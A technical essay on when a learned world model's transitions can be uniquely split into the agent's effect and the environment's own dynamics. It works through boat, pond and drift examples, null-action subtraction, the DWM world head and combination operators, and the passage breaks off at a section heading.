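# When a learned transition model can be split into the agent's effect and the environment's own change

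## What it means to split a transition model, and why accurate prediction does not settle the split

A transition model gives a system's next state, or a probability distribution over next states, from its current state and an agent's action. Engineers have long written such models by hand for vehicles and machines. Researchers in artificial intelligence now train neural networks as transition models, and a learned one is usually called a "world model". *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a set of latent states, which are not observed directly, and a transition model that depends on the action. Such a model predicts change from both the agent's actions and the environment's own dynamics.

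The data used to train a transition model combine the agent's effect with the environment's own change. When a skipper works the throttle on a drifting boat, for example, the log records only where the boat ended up. Splitting the trained model means separating it into an environment part (the river's drift) and an action part (the effect of the throttle). Even if the model predicts perfectly, there may be more than one way to split it.

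### States, actions and what "identifiable" means

The state s contains the information about the present needed to predict the next state, such as the boat's position. The action a is what the agent does next. The transition model F(s, a) returns the next state or, if the outcome is partly random, a distribution over next states. The behaviour policy is the rule used to choose the actions in the training data. It might be a human skipper, a random number generator or an earlier version of the agent.

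One action, called the null action or a0, often serves as a reference for doing nothing. In *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, Wilkins and Stathis (2023) give as examples zero force on a cart and the "noop" of a video game, where the player presses no button. In their framework, a person has to pick the null action explicitly.

A quantity is identifiable if the data distribution, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one value for it. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give a strict and a relaxed version for world models. The strict version requires any two candidate models that produce the same data distribution to be identical. This is usually too strict, since a robot's model of a table could store the red block in slot 1 and the blue block in slot 2, or the reverse, without changing anything of interest. The relaxed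 version therefore lets the two models differ by transformations that preserve whatever the model is needed for. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) uses the term "structural" for guarantees that a learned quantity matches the real one. These guarantees also assume that a model of the chosen kind generated the data.

### The same problem in animals

Biologists encountered this problem long before anyone trained a world model. The image on an animal's retina shifts both when the animal moves its eyes and when its surroundings move. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) explains that sensory receptors cannot distinguish the two cases, so the central nervous system has to.

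*Das Reafferenzprinzip* (von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950) named the two parts. Reafference is sensory input that the animal's own action causes, and exafference is input from any other cause. Their field had mostly studied reflexes, which run from stimulus to response. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt started instead with the motor command and asked what the nervous system does with the input that the command causes (Hoffmann, 2018, *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*). They proposed that a copy of the command cancels the expected input, and that the animal treats the residual as a sign of external events (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021, *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*).

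A fly turns to follow its visual surroundings when they rotate, but not when its own movement causes the same visual flow. In their best-known experiment, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the flow. Once the fly started to move, it circled continuously. This would not have happened if the nervous system simply switched the reflex off during movement. They interpreted the circling as a sign that the copy of the command was now adding to the input it normally cancels.

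Subtracting the predicted self-caused input works only if the prediction is right. Hoffmann describes an experiment in which a physician, Kornmüller, paralysed people's eye muscles with curare and told them to look to the right. Their eyes didn't move, so the expected image shift never came. They saw the whole scene jump to the right because the brain attributed its own prediction error to the world.

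Wilkins and Stathis argue that if an agent only ever experiences a mixture of self-caused and external change, it is not obvious how its internal model could come to represent the self-caused share alone. The 1950 theory describes how an animal can use a split it already has, but not how it could learn one.

### A boat that moves by 4 + a

Let s be a boat's position along a river in metres. Each minute the boat moves 4 + a metres, where a is the logged throttle setting (0, 1 or 2). The transition model is then F(s, a) = s + 4 + a. The old position carries over under every action, so splitting the model means dividing the movement, 4 + a, between the agent's effect and the environment's own change.

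The most natural explanation is that the 4 comes from the current and the a from the skipper. The engine could also be idling in gear at setting 0 and pushing the boat 4 metres a minute through still water, or the current could contribute 1 metre and the idling engine 3. The boat ends up in the same place under all three explanations at every throttle setting, so models built on them have identical prediction errors, both on the training data and on any amount of new data from that river.

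The general statement takes one line. Suppose the model is a sum of an environment part e and an action part c, so that F(s, a) = e(s) + c(s, a). Take any function h of the state. Then

[e(s) + h(s)] + [c(s, a) − h(s)] = F(s, a).

Adding h(s) to e and subtracting it from c leaves their sum unchanged, so the predictions are the same for every h, and neither a larger network nor a longer log can determine it. Every alternative split has this form. If e + c and e′ + c′ agree for every state and action, then e′(s) − e(s) = c(s, a) − c′(s, a). The left side does not depend on a, so both sides equal a function of s alone, which is h(s).

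The difference between two actions in the same state, c(s, a) − c(s, a′), is the same under every split, because h cancels and leaves F(s, a) − F(s, a′). For example, throttle 2 always carries the boat 2 metres further than throttle 0. But F does not determine the zero point of c, and h can set it differently in each state. A split can therefore attribute the motion common to all throttle settings to the current in midstream and to the engine near the bank.

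The same algebra appears in reinforcement learning. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after an action, as a state value V(s) plus an "advantage" A(s, a). They point out that adding a constant to V and subtracting it from A leaves Q unchanged, and they report that the plain sum performed poorly in practice. They therefore add a constraint that fixes the zero point of the advantages. One version sets the advantage of the best action to zero. The other, which they used in all their experiments, makes the advantages average to zero over the actions.

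The same decrees give the boat four different histories. (For the third row, suppose that further is better.)

| Rule that fixes the zero point | Environment part of the change | Action part at a = 0, 1, 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action part is zero at a = 0 | 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Action part averages to zero | 5 | −1, 0, 1 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Action part is zero at the best action | 6 | −2, −1, 0 | 4, 5, 6 |
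| Everything belongs to the agent | 0 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

The first row is the null-action rule, probably the one most people would reach for.

Another way to choose a split is to prefer the smallest correction. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) adds a neural network to an incomplete physical equation. Because the network could absorb all of the dynamics, the method seeks the network term with the smallest norm. This term is unique if the family of physical models is a Chebyshev set, meaning that every point outside it has exactly one nearest member. For the boat, the same approach makes the action part as small as possible, in squared size averaged over the log. If the skipper used the three settings equally often, the environment's part is 5. If the skipper chose setting 2 on four days out of five and setting 0 otherwise, it is 5.6,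 even though the river is the same.

A split can also be unique for a structural reason. *NN-OpInf* (2026), a method for learning dynamics as a sum of separate blocks, gives an example. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and a skew-symmetric one in exactly one way, because only the zero matrix is both. If the skew-symmetric block is replaced with an unconstrained one, the split is no longer unique, since symmetric pieces can move from one block to the other. The split e(s) + c(s, a) has the same problem, because any function of the state alone can go in either term.

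### What depends on the choice

A planner that compares actions from the same state does not need the split, because it ranks the values of F, which h does not change. People, including Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) in *DWM*, cite planning as a reason to want the split, but any gain there must be indirect, for instance because separate training signals make F more accurate. *DWM* also notes that writing a prediction as a sum of two components does not by itself make the components correspond to the world and the action.

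The split matters when the model is transferred to a new environment, such as when the boat is moved from the river to a lake. If the 4 metres a minute came from the current, the boat now stays still at throttle 0. If it came from an idling engine, the boat still moves 4 metres a minute. The two splits now differ by 4 metres a minute in their predictions, though no river data could distinguish them. Wilkins and Stathis discuss a two-legged robot whose model of its own movements was trained on flat ground. The model included the pull of gravity in the robot's own effect, and they argue that the robot would fail to stabilise itself on Mars.

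Credit assignment, the task of working out which actions earned a reward, needs the split because some rewards would have arrived anyway. Auditing needs it most directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) suggests that researchers could recover world models from trained agents and use them to debug the agents' behaviour. An auditor who does this will want to know how much of a predicted harm to attribute to the agent, and the answer depends on where the action part is set to zero. If it is set to zero at the best action, an agent that always takes that action has an action part of exactly zero in every state. This rule suits value learning, but an audit that used it would attribute none of the harm to such an agent, and the model's test error would not reveal the problem.

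In Kori and Russo's terms, h is a harmless transformation if we only compare actions in a given state, but not if we assign responsibility.

### Seeing an action, setting it, and asking about yesterday

So far the log has correctly reflected the throttle's effect, but a log can be misleading. Suppose that on half of all days a headwind pushes the boat back by 2 metres a minute. The log does not record the wind, but the skipper feels it and sets the throttle to 2 on windy days and 0 on calm days. The boat moves by 4 + a + w, where w is −2 on windy days and 0 on calm days, so it moves 4 metres every minute. A model that learns from this log predicts 4 metres at either setting. Its predictions are always correct, but they imply that the throttle has no effect.

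How far, then, does the boat go at throttle 0? The answer depends on which of three things the question means.

On days when the skipper leaves the throttle at 0, the boat moves 4 metres a minute, because those days are calm. If someone else sets the throttle to 0 regardless of the weather, the boat moves 3 metres a minute on average. Yesterday the boat moved 4 metres a minute with the throttle at 2, so there must have been a headwind, and at throttle 0 it would have moved 2 metres a minute.

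These are the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. P(y | x) describes the outcome y among cases where one observes x, and P(y | do(x)) describes it when someone sets x. A counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), describes what the outcome would have been under x in a case where x′ and y′ actually occurred. Pearl argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that questions at one level cannot be answered with information from a lower level alone. Even a controlled experiment does not reach the third level, because nobody can go back and see how the treated patients would have done without the drug. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues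 showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to determine the interventional and counterfactual answers. The answer of 2 for yesterday's boat depended on knowing that the effects of wind and throttle add.

Kori and Russo give three conditions under which a prediction conditional on an action also predicts what would happen if someone set that action. First, every action must have some chance of occurring in every state. Second, the recorded outcome of an action must be the one that setting it would have produced. Third, either the actions are chosen at random or no unrecorded factor influences both action and outcome. Otherwise the model gives "only a predictive conditional". The skipper's log fails the third condition because the wind, which it doesn't record, influences both the skipper's actions and their outcomes.

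Randomising the throttle would fix this particular problem, and the average change in the log would then be 3 + a. But the data still wouldn't show how much of the 3 is the agent's effect and how much is the environment's own change.

### Four questions to keep apart

Results on splitting transition models are easier to compare when grouped by the question they answer. Four questions cover most of the results. I chose this grouping for convenience, and no theorem establishes that there are exactly four.

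The headwind is one obstacle to determining the function F from the data. Another is a behaviour policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because the log then contains only one action per state, so actions can't be compared in the same state. Such data lack action excitation, which is how much the action still varies once the state is known.

A boat's log lists positions, but a model that learns from camera images has to form its own coordinates for the state. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate problem from learning the transition. Under their assumptions, which include linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, a model can recover the true state up to a rotation or reflection Q. If the true average next state is Az + Ba, for state z and action a, the model's version is Q(Az + Ba), so a current that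 runs east on the true chart may run north on the learned one. Recovering the state does not by itself recover the dynamics. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) write in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that their theorem covers the state, and that the transition under each action "must still be learned".

Knowing F perfectly does not determine how to divide it, because the ambiguity h(s) remains. Someone still has to choose a zero point and a rule for combining the parts, since addition is only one option.

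The fourth question is what the random disturbance was in a single event. Even if we have answered the first three, and so know the throttle's effect to the centimetre and agree on the current's share, we can only forecast that a boat at throttle 0 will move 3 metres a minute on average. For yesterday's boat the figure was 2, and finding it required working out that the wind had blown.

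## A block on a tilted table: subtracting what happens when the agent does nothing

In one simulated task that Zhang and colleagues built for *DWM*, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a tilted table. When the pusher pauses, the block keeps sliding downhill. It is natural to treat that slide as the environment part and the rest of the motion as the action part. The null-action rule from the boat example makes this split by setting the action part to zero at the null action a0 in every state, which is enough to make the additive split unique.

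Write the change in state as F(s, a) − s = e(s) + c(s, a), with c(s, a0) = 0 for every s. Then

F(s, a0) − s = e(s) + c(s, a0) = e(s),

F(s, a) − F(s, a0) = [e(s) + c(s, a)] − [e(s) + c(s, a0)] = c(s, a).

The left-hand sides contain only F, s and the two actions, so the choice of F and a0 determines both parts. The function h(s) from the previous section can no longer be added to e, because the action part would then be −h(s) at a0, where it must be zero. This kind of split always exists, because the two left-hand sides add up to F(s, a) − s for any F.

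The proof holds even if the effects of pushing and sliding don't physically add up. If a push also makes the block slide faster, the extra sliding goes into the action part. *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (2018) proves the same result for functions of any number of variables. The split into terms is unique if each term is zero whenever any of its own variables is zero.

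But the answer depends on a0. Another of the *DWM* tasks, TwoRoom-W, has an agent crossing two rooms while a constant drift carries it (4, 2) pixels per step. Its position changes according to

p′ = p + u + (4, 2),

where u is the action after scaling. Suppose u = (3, −1), so that the agent moves (7, 1) in total. Measured against the null action, the environment part is (4, 2) and the action part is (3, −1). Now suppose the agent's scaled actions average (2, 0), and take that average as the reference. The environment part becomes (6, 2) and the action part (1, −1). Both splits are unique given their reference, and both add up to (7, 1). As with the boat, an average reference also changes with the agent's habits.

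*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls a decomposition "anchored" if it uses one reference point and "marginal" if it uses a distribution of them. Any marginal decomposition is an average of anchored ones, so it averages the outcomes, which can differ from taking the outcome of the average action. For example, an agent with a wall on its left might try to step one pixel left or right equally often. Its average action is to stay put, but the wall blocks the steps to the left, so its average movement is half a pixel to the right.

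The version of dueling networks that Wang and colleagues adopted, discussed in the previous section, also uses the average. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) points out that these networks' "value" output is the mean of the state's action values. This mean equals the state's real value only in special cases, such as when the agent chooses its actions uniformly at random.

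### Which action counts as doing nothing

An all-zero action doesn't always mean doing nothing. *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models* (2026) uses robots whose actions are absolute joint positions, so an all-zero command would send each joint to its zero position. The paper's "no-operation" reference instead repeats the robot's current joint positions.

The problem is subtler in the block-pushing task, because a zero action leaves the pusher on the table. In the standard version, PushT, an action shifts the target position that the pusher moves towards, according to *Search or Scoring?* (2026). If the table is tilted and the pusher is just below the block, the pusher holds the block up. Subtraction gives the agent no credit for this, because the block would also have stayed put under a zero action. If the pusher then moves aside, subtraction assigns the whole slide to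 the action part.

Some researchers reject the null action altogether. Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent can affect its own survival by doing nothing while an enemy approaches. They compare each outcome with what normally happens, which they take to be the most common outcome across all the available actions. The difference is the "controlled effect". They tested it in a grid world where an agent had to pick up a ball while "demons" wandered about on their own. With two or three moving demons, an agent that learned from total changes never managed to pick up the ball, whereas one that learned from controlled effects did about equally well however many demons there were. (With motionless demons the total changes worked better, since there was nothing to filter out and no extra model to train.)

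A year later, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I do that?*, replaced the most common outcome with the average one. They illustrate the choice with an agent standing next to a bomb. The agent loses health if it moves left or stays where it is, and escapes if it moves right. They write that under their formula no change in health is normal, so the agent gets the blame for a loss. With only these three actions, equally weighted, the formula doesn't quite give that result. If the explosion costs one unit of health, the possible references give:

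| Reference | Environment part | Move left | Stay | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of staying (null action) | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Most common outcome | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Average outcome | −2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | +2/3 |
| No loss of health | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row shows the intended result, and the average comes close to it only if the agent has many other ways to escape. The 2020 rule was meant as an alternative to the null action, but here it gives exactly the same result. Both papers acknowledge that their measure of normality is "far from ideal" and suggest that an agent should learn what is normal from context.

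Wilkins and Stathis call the objection to the null action "a conceptual oversight". By definition, they attribute whatever happens when the agent does nothing to the environment, including the explosion. This definition is consistent and makes the arithmetic simple, but it can't settle the disagreement, which is about whether an agent that could have walked away should be held responsible for staying. Anyone who audits an agent has to choose a baseline for such cases on other grounds.

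### Subtraction with a learned model

Wilkins and Stathis train one network, f(x, a), to predict how the agent's observation x changes after action a. Their environment part is f(x, ∅), where ∅ is the null action, and their action part is f(x, a) − f(x, ∅). During training they compare the sum of the two parts with the observed change. The f(x, ∅) terms cancel in that sum, so the loss is an ordinary prediction loss. The network therefore learns only the transition model, and they compute the split by querying it twice, once with a and once with ∅.

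In Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right or not at all, this method put the effect of gravity in the environment part. In the video game Freeway, it separated the chicken that the player moves from the passing cars. In a harder test, the agent was on a randomly rotating platform in a 3D scene and could also turn its own view. When the two rotations went in opposite directions, they cancelled out in the image. The method could still estimate both, helped by the platform's colour, which indicated which way the platform would turn next.

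The environment part in Cartpole also includes any speed left over from the agent's earlier pushes, because subtraction over a single step compares only the current action with doing nothing. To measure longer-lasting effects, Wilkins and Stathis propose following the action with a run of null actions, but they leave this for future work.

Corcoll and colleagues train the two parts separately. Their network has a "normal" branch that sees only the current observation and a "controlled" branch that also sees the action. The training loss is

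(error of controlled + normal)² + α × (error of normal alone)²,

where both errors are measured against the observed change, averaged over the data, and α is a weight. The second term is what makes the split unique. A branch that can't see the action minimises its squared error by predicting the average change over the actions in the data, and the controlled branch then has to supply the difference. The reference action never appears in the formula, but the data contain one: the average behaviour of whoever collected them. Corcoll and colleagues used 500,000 samples from a random policy for their image experiments, and they say that the method needs varied data for each action.

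They compared this with a network that finds what the agent controls by working out which action the agent took. In a game with an agent and a randomly moving spider, that network identified the action 88% of the time but failed to mark the agent's pixels correctly. Their network marked the agent's pixels accurately and did not mark the spider.

### How DWM trains its world head

*DWM* ("Decomposed World Model") starts from the null action but doesn't compute the split by subtraction. It extends existing world models, mainly LeWM, which encodes each camera image as a latent state z of 192 numbers. LeWM's predictor uses the last three latent states and actions to predict the next latent state.

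Zhang and colleagues define the "world effect" as the expected next latent state if the current action were zero, minus the current latent state. The history, including earlier actions, stays the same. The action effect is the rest of the change. This is the subtraction from the start of the section, but in latent space. Zhang and colleagues don't need Wilkins and Stathis's assumption that the environment's own change is the same whichever action the agent takes, because their action effect includes any interaction between the action and that change.

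The method adds a second output to the predictor, called the "world head", rather than feeding the predictor a zero action. Both outputs are computed from the same internal state, which already contains information about the current action. The action part is ẑ − w, where ẑ is the full prediction and w is the world head's output. This splits the whole predicted latent state, whereas the definition splits the change in that state. To match the definition, the world head would have to output the current latent state plus the world effect.

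Two extra losses are supposed to give w its meaning. To compute the contrastive loss, the training program pairs each history in a batch with its original action and with an action borrowed from another example. It runs the world head on both pairs and scales the outputs to length one. The loss is low when the two outputs for the same history point in the same direction and outputs for different histories point in different directions. Without the second condition, the world head could satisfy the first by always giving the same output.

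The orthogonality loss is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and ẑ − w. It is zero when the two are perpendicular, and it is meant to stop them from carrying the same information. Zhang and colleagues keep the ordinary prediction loss throughout training. They then discard the world head, and the planner uses only the full prediction.

### Better planning

*DWM* was tested on three tasks in which something moves without the agent. The planner samples a few hundred action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each leads, keeps those that end nearest the goal, and samples again around them. The success rates are averages over three planner seeds, with 50 start-goal pairs per seed.

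| Task | What moves without the agent | LeWM, no such motion | LeWM | LeWM with *DWM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT-W | Block slides on a tilted table | 94% | 32% | 44% |
| Reacher-W | Gravity pulls on a robot arm | 82% | 60% | 70.7% |
| TwoRoom-W | Constant drift | 94% | 60% | 76.7% |

Two other methods for separating the contents of a latent state stayed within six percentage points of plain LeWM on every task. *DWM* also improved a different world model, DINO-WM, by 10.2 points on average.

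The gain probably came from a more accurate full prediction, since planning doesn't need the split. On Reacher-W, the average one-step error in the arm's joint angles fell from 0.046 to 0.033 radians. On PushT-W, the error in latent space fell by 90%.

Latent errors are harder to compare because each model learns its own latent space, and the units can differ. On TwoRoom-W the squared error fell by 32%, but the variance of the predictions across actions fell by 35%, so part of the improvement could come from a shrunken latent space. The higher planning success on the same task is better evidence.

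Zhang and colleagues also checked whether plain LeWM had seen too few null actions. They retrained it on PushT-W data in which 30% of the frames had a zero action, and its success rate was 30%, compared with 32% before. They conclude that the problem is the training objective, not the data. That seems reasonable for planning, but the result is much less informative about the split, because they don't report whether the retrained model predicted the slide under a zero action any better. Subtraction requires only that prediction, which could have improved a lot without helping the planner.

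The evidence that both extra losses matter is weak. In a separate comparison on PushT-W with 50 start–goal pairs, the planner succeeded 16 times with neither loss, 20 times with the contrastive loss alone and 22 times with both, so the evidence for the orthogonality loss is just two extra successes.

### Is the world head's output the null-action change?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the world head's output depended on the action. They held the history fixed, tried random actions and measured how much each output varied.

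| Task | Variance of full prediction | Variance of world head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT-W | 0.864 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 |
| TwoRoom-W | 0.0847 | 0.000376 | 0.0045 |
| Reacher-W | 0.0072 | 0.00008 | 0.0107 |

The world head barely responds to the action, which is what the contrastive loss was meant to achieve. The PushT-W model was then tested under two gravity settings absent from its training. The action part ẑ − w pointed in almost the same direction as under the original gravity, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. Planning success stayed at 44%, compared with 30% for plain LeWM.

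We would see this result if the world head had learned the null-action change, but also if it had learned something else. In the drifting room, a head could output p + (4, 2), which is the right answer for a null action. It could also output p + (6, 2), the answer for the average action in the earlier example, or p, the current position with no drift. None of these outputs depends on the current action, so all three would pass the invariance test.

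Training doesn't rule out the wrong answers either. If we rotate every output of the world head by the same angle, the outputs change but their directions relative to each other don't, so the contrastive loss stays the same. Doubling the outputs also leaves this loss unchanged, because it depends only on their directions.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that shows how much one can hope for from this kind of training. It considers pairs of images that share some hidden variables, the "content", and may differ in others, the "style". Under conditions that include a smooth and invertible process for generating the images, contrastive learning recovers the content up to an unknown invertible function. The learned representation has all the information about the content and none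 about the style, but its values need not equal the true ones. In *DWM* the history plays the role of content and the action that of style. So even if the theorem applied in full, the world head's output w might contain everything needed to work out the null-action prediction without being equal to it, and subtracting w from ẑ only makes sense if the two are equal.

The orthogonality loss connects w to the full prediction, but it adds only one equation for a given history and action, and w has 192 unknown numbers. It can also penalise the correct split. In the drifting room, for example, the true drift (4, 2) and the true push (3, −1) are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.71. Real latent states aren't pixel coordinates, and the encoder could in principle learn a space where the true drift and push are perpendicular, but Zhang and colleagues give no evidence that it does.

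The gravity test doesn't distinguish the candidates either. Measured against an average action, the action part in the drifting room is (1, −1) for any drift, so it would also look stable if the drift changed. The cosine of 0.9991 is also hard to interpret. *DWM* splits the whole next latent state, so ẑ − w may mostly describe the scene, which hardly changes in one step under any gravity. Comparing the full predictions ẑ across gravity settings would show how impressive 0.9991 is, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

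The paper also doesn't directly compare the world head with the null-action change, either in the main text or in the appendices. The comparison would be easy in a simulator. One could reset the task to the same state, apply a zero action, encode the resulting image and see how close w comes to it. Comparing w with the average over many actions as well would show which reference the head had learned. Until someone does this, the world head is best thought of as a training aid, and an auditor shouldn't read its output as the environment part.

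An auditor can split the learned model more simply, because the ordinary prediction head is still available after training. The auditor can give it a zero action, treat the output as the environment's contribution, and subtract that from the prediction for the actual action to get the agent's effect. The proof at the start of the section shows that this split is unique.

Subtracting the null-action prediction doesn't guarantee that the learned model is right about the null action. Suppose the model is exact for every action the agent actually takes but overshoots by ε(s) at the null action a0. The environment part is then too large by ε(s), and the action part of every action taken is too small by the same amount. This is the earlier ambiguity h(s) in the form of a prediction error, and tests on the agent's usual actions can't detect it.

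Such errors can be large. *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026) reports a test in which a model generated video of a robot arm with all future actions set to zero. A second step estimated from the video how far the arm's tip moved. In successful demonstrations the tip moved 0.351 metres on average. With zero actions it should have stayed still, but in the best model's videos it apparently moved 0.30 metres. Some of that may be error in estimating motion from the video, but an auditor who used this model's null-action prediction as the baseline could attribute most of the arm's movement to the environment. Recordings of real pauses would reveal the error, if the agent ever paused during data collection.

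## A damped oscillator and an overflowing tank: how the combination operator changes the split

The null-action split in the previous section assumes that the environment part and the action part combine by addition. They could instead combine by multiplication, or one could act on the result of the other. Each of these combination operators can reproduce the same transitions exactly while attributing a different share of the change to the agent.

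Suppose a pond contains x kilograms of salt. An agent adds a kilograms in the morning, and half the salt then washes out, leaving x′ = 0.5(x + a). If x = 8 and a = 4, the day ends with 6 kilograms. With the null action, a = 0, it would have ended with 4.

| Combination operator | Environment part | Action part |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | subtract 4 | add 2 |
| Multiplication | multiply by 0.5 | multiply by 1.5 |
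| Act first, then evolve | halve | add 4 |
| Evolve first, then act | halve | add 2 |

Every row starts at 8, ends at 6 and uses the same null action. The 4 is the salt the agent put in, and the 2 is how much of it remains in the evening. An auditor might want the 4 to check a discharge permit and the 2 to estimate harm to the fish.

However, the transition model doesn't show that the agent acted in the morning. If half the salt washed out first and the agent then added 0.5a, the formula for x′ would be the same. The 4 therefore depends on the assumed order of events.

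Multiplication suits other cases better. Suppose 100 grams of algae grow by a factor of 1.2 on their own, and the agent's fertiliser multiplies the result by 1.5, for a total of 180 grams. If we apply the agent's effect last, its share is 180 − 120 = 60 grams. If we apply it first, its share is 150 − 100 = 50 grams. The 10-gram difference is the extra growth that occurs only when both causes are present, which statisticians call an interaction. As a factor, the agent's effect is 1.5 in either order.

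Whether an interaction exists depends on the scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives two formulas for a trial of two treatments, where p11 is the response rate with both, p10 and p01 are the rates with each treatment alone, and p00 is the rate with neither. On the additive scale, the interaction is p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, and 0 means no interaction. On the multiplicative scale, it is p11 × p00 / (p10 × p01), and 1 means no interaction. For the algae, the first formula gives 180 − 150 − 120 + 100 = 10 and the second gives exactly 1.

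If two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. Suppose an action always adds the same amount d and always multiplies the outcome by the same factor r. Then the null-action outcome F(s, a0) satisfies F(s, a0) × (r − 1) = d in every state, so either r is 1 and the action does nothing, or F(s, a0) is the same in every state.

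### When the action part depends on the action alone

The weak claim about an additive split is that F(s, a) = e(s) + c(s, a), where the action part may depend on the state. The previous section showed that this is true of every transition model. The strong claim, which can be false, is that F(s, a) = e(s) + c(a), so an action has the same effect in every state.

The strong claim holds exactly when F(s, a) − F(s, a0) is the same in every state. If F(s, a) = e(s) + c(a), the difference is c(a) − c(a0), which doesn't contain s. Conversely, if the difference never varies with the state, we can call it c(a) and set e(s) = F(s, a0). To test the claim on a pair of states s and s′, compute

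F(s, a) − F(s, a0) − F(s′, a) + F(s′, a0),

which has to be zero. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, call this combination an interaction contrast. In the anchored decomposition, it is what remains after the effect of changing only the state and the effect of changing only the action.

The pond passes the test, because 4 kilograms of added salt always leave 2 kilograms behind. The algae fail, because the same dose of fertiliser adds 60 grams to a stock of 100 grams and 120 grams to a stock of 200. They pass if we take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. *Estimation of a semiparametric transformation model* (2008) develops ways to estimate an unknown transformation of this kind from data.

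Some interactions can't be removed by changing units. If a water tank is full, pouring in more water doesn't change its level, but the same amount of water raises the level of a half-empty tank. No invertible transformation of the level can make these two effects equal, because it would have to turn a zero difference into a nonzero one or the reverse.

Passing the test doesn't determine the operator either. In the pond, when a = 4, the action part at every x is 2 with addition and 4 with acting first. Both values depend only on the action, because halving shrinks all differences by the same proportion.

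An auditor can compute the contrast for a learned model by querying the model at several states, but this only tests the model. Testing the world requires logged transitions, which are noisy. Statisticians have developed suitable methods for medical and economic data, which test whether a treatment has the same average effect on everyone. For a transition model, the treatment is action a instead of a0, the patient's characteristics are the state, and the outcome is a coordinate of the next state.

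In *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Yu (2026) estimates the variance of the average effect across people with different characteristics, which is zero if the effect doesn't vary with them. When the effect is constant, the usual estimate's sampling variance collapses towards zero, so the standard normal approximation fails. Splitting the sample brings back another bias. Yu computes the parts of the variance on separate subsamples but uses the same auxiliary models for all of them, which makes their biases cancel. On data from a job-training programme, the test found variation that older nonparametric tests had missed. So passing a weak test is poor evidence that an action part depends on the action alone.

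It also matters which variables the test covers. *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2026) tests whether the average effect varies with a few characteristics the researcher chooses, so individual effects can differ even when its null hypothesis is true. An auditor who tested only whether the effect of adding water varied with the weather could miss that it varied with the water level. In *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers*, Dukes, Stensrud and colleagues (2024) design their tests to detect variation that matters for decisions, where choosing a treatment for each person gives different results from applying one rule to everybody. An auditor could use such a test to look for actions that are safe in most states and harmful in a few.

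World models written as code make the choice of operator easy to see. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write "action functions" for the direct effects of actions and a "dynamic function" for updates that happen regardless, such as paying fixed salaries. Both kinds output changes in the state. Suppose an action hires a worker in a simulated business. If both functions read the old state, the action function has to include the worker's first salary. If the dynamic function runs after the hiring, it deducts that salary instead. The company's budget is the same in both programs, but the salary is part of the agent's effect in the first and part of the environment's own change in the second. The procedure that refines the code checks the predicted state and whether the action was allowed, so both programs would get the same score.

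### Acting before, during or after the environment's change

So far we have kept the total fixed and divided it in different ways. If we keep the two parts fixed instead, the order in which we apply them can change the total. Adding 4 kilograms of salt to a pond that holds 8 and then washing out half leaves 6. Washing out half and then adding 4 leaves 8. If the agent adds the salt steadily during the day while the pond drains at a steady proportional rate, about 6.9 kilograms remain.

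Engineers who simulate physical systems often use such orderings as approximations. Blanes, Casas and Murua (2024), in *Splitting methods for differential equations*, give the error for two linear processes, with matrices F₁ and F₂, that run at the same time for a short period h:

e^{h(F₁ + F₂)} − e^{hF₂}e^{hF₁} = ½h²(F₁F₂ − F₂F₁) + terms of order h³.

The first term is the exact result of running both together, and the second is the result of running F₁ and then F₂. If F₁F₂ = F₂F₁, the order makes no difference and the approximation is exact. This problem didn't arise with the boat because the current and the engine each shift its position by an amount that doesn't depend on where it is.

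Halving the time step h cuts the leading error of a single step to a quarter. If a model predicts only a hundredth of a second ahead, the environment has little time to alter what an action did, so the order in which the two effects are applied hardly matters. The order can matter more in models that take longer steps, such as *DWM*, for which Zhang and colleagues used only every fifth frame. Even when the order doesn't affect the total change, it can affect how much of it is attributed to the agent and how much to the environment, as it did for the algae.

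### Why a two-stage model needs the null action

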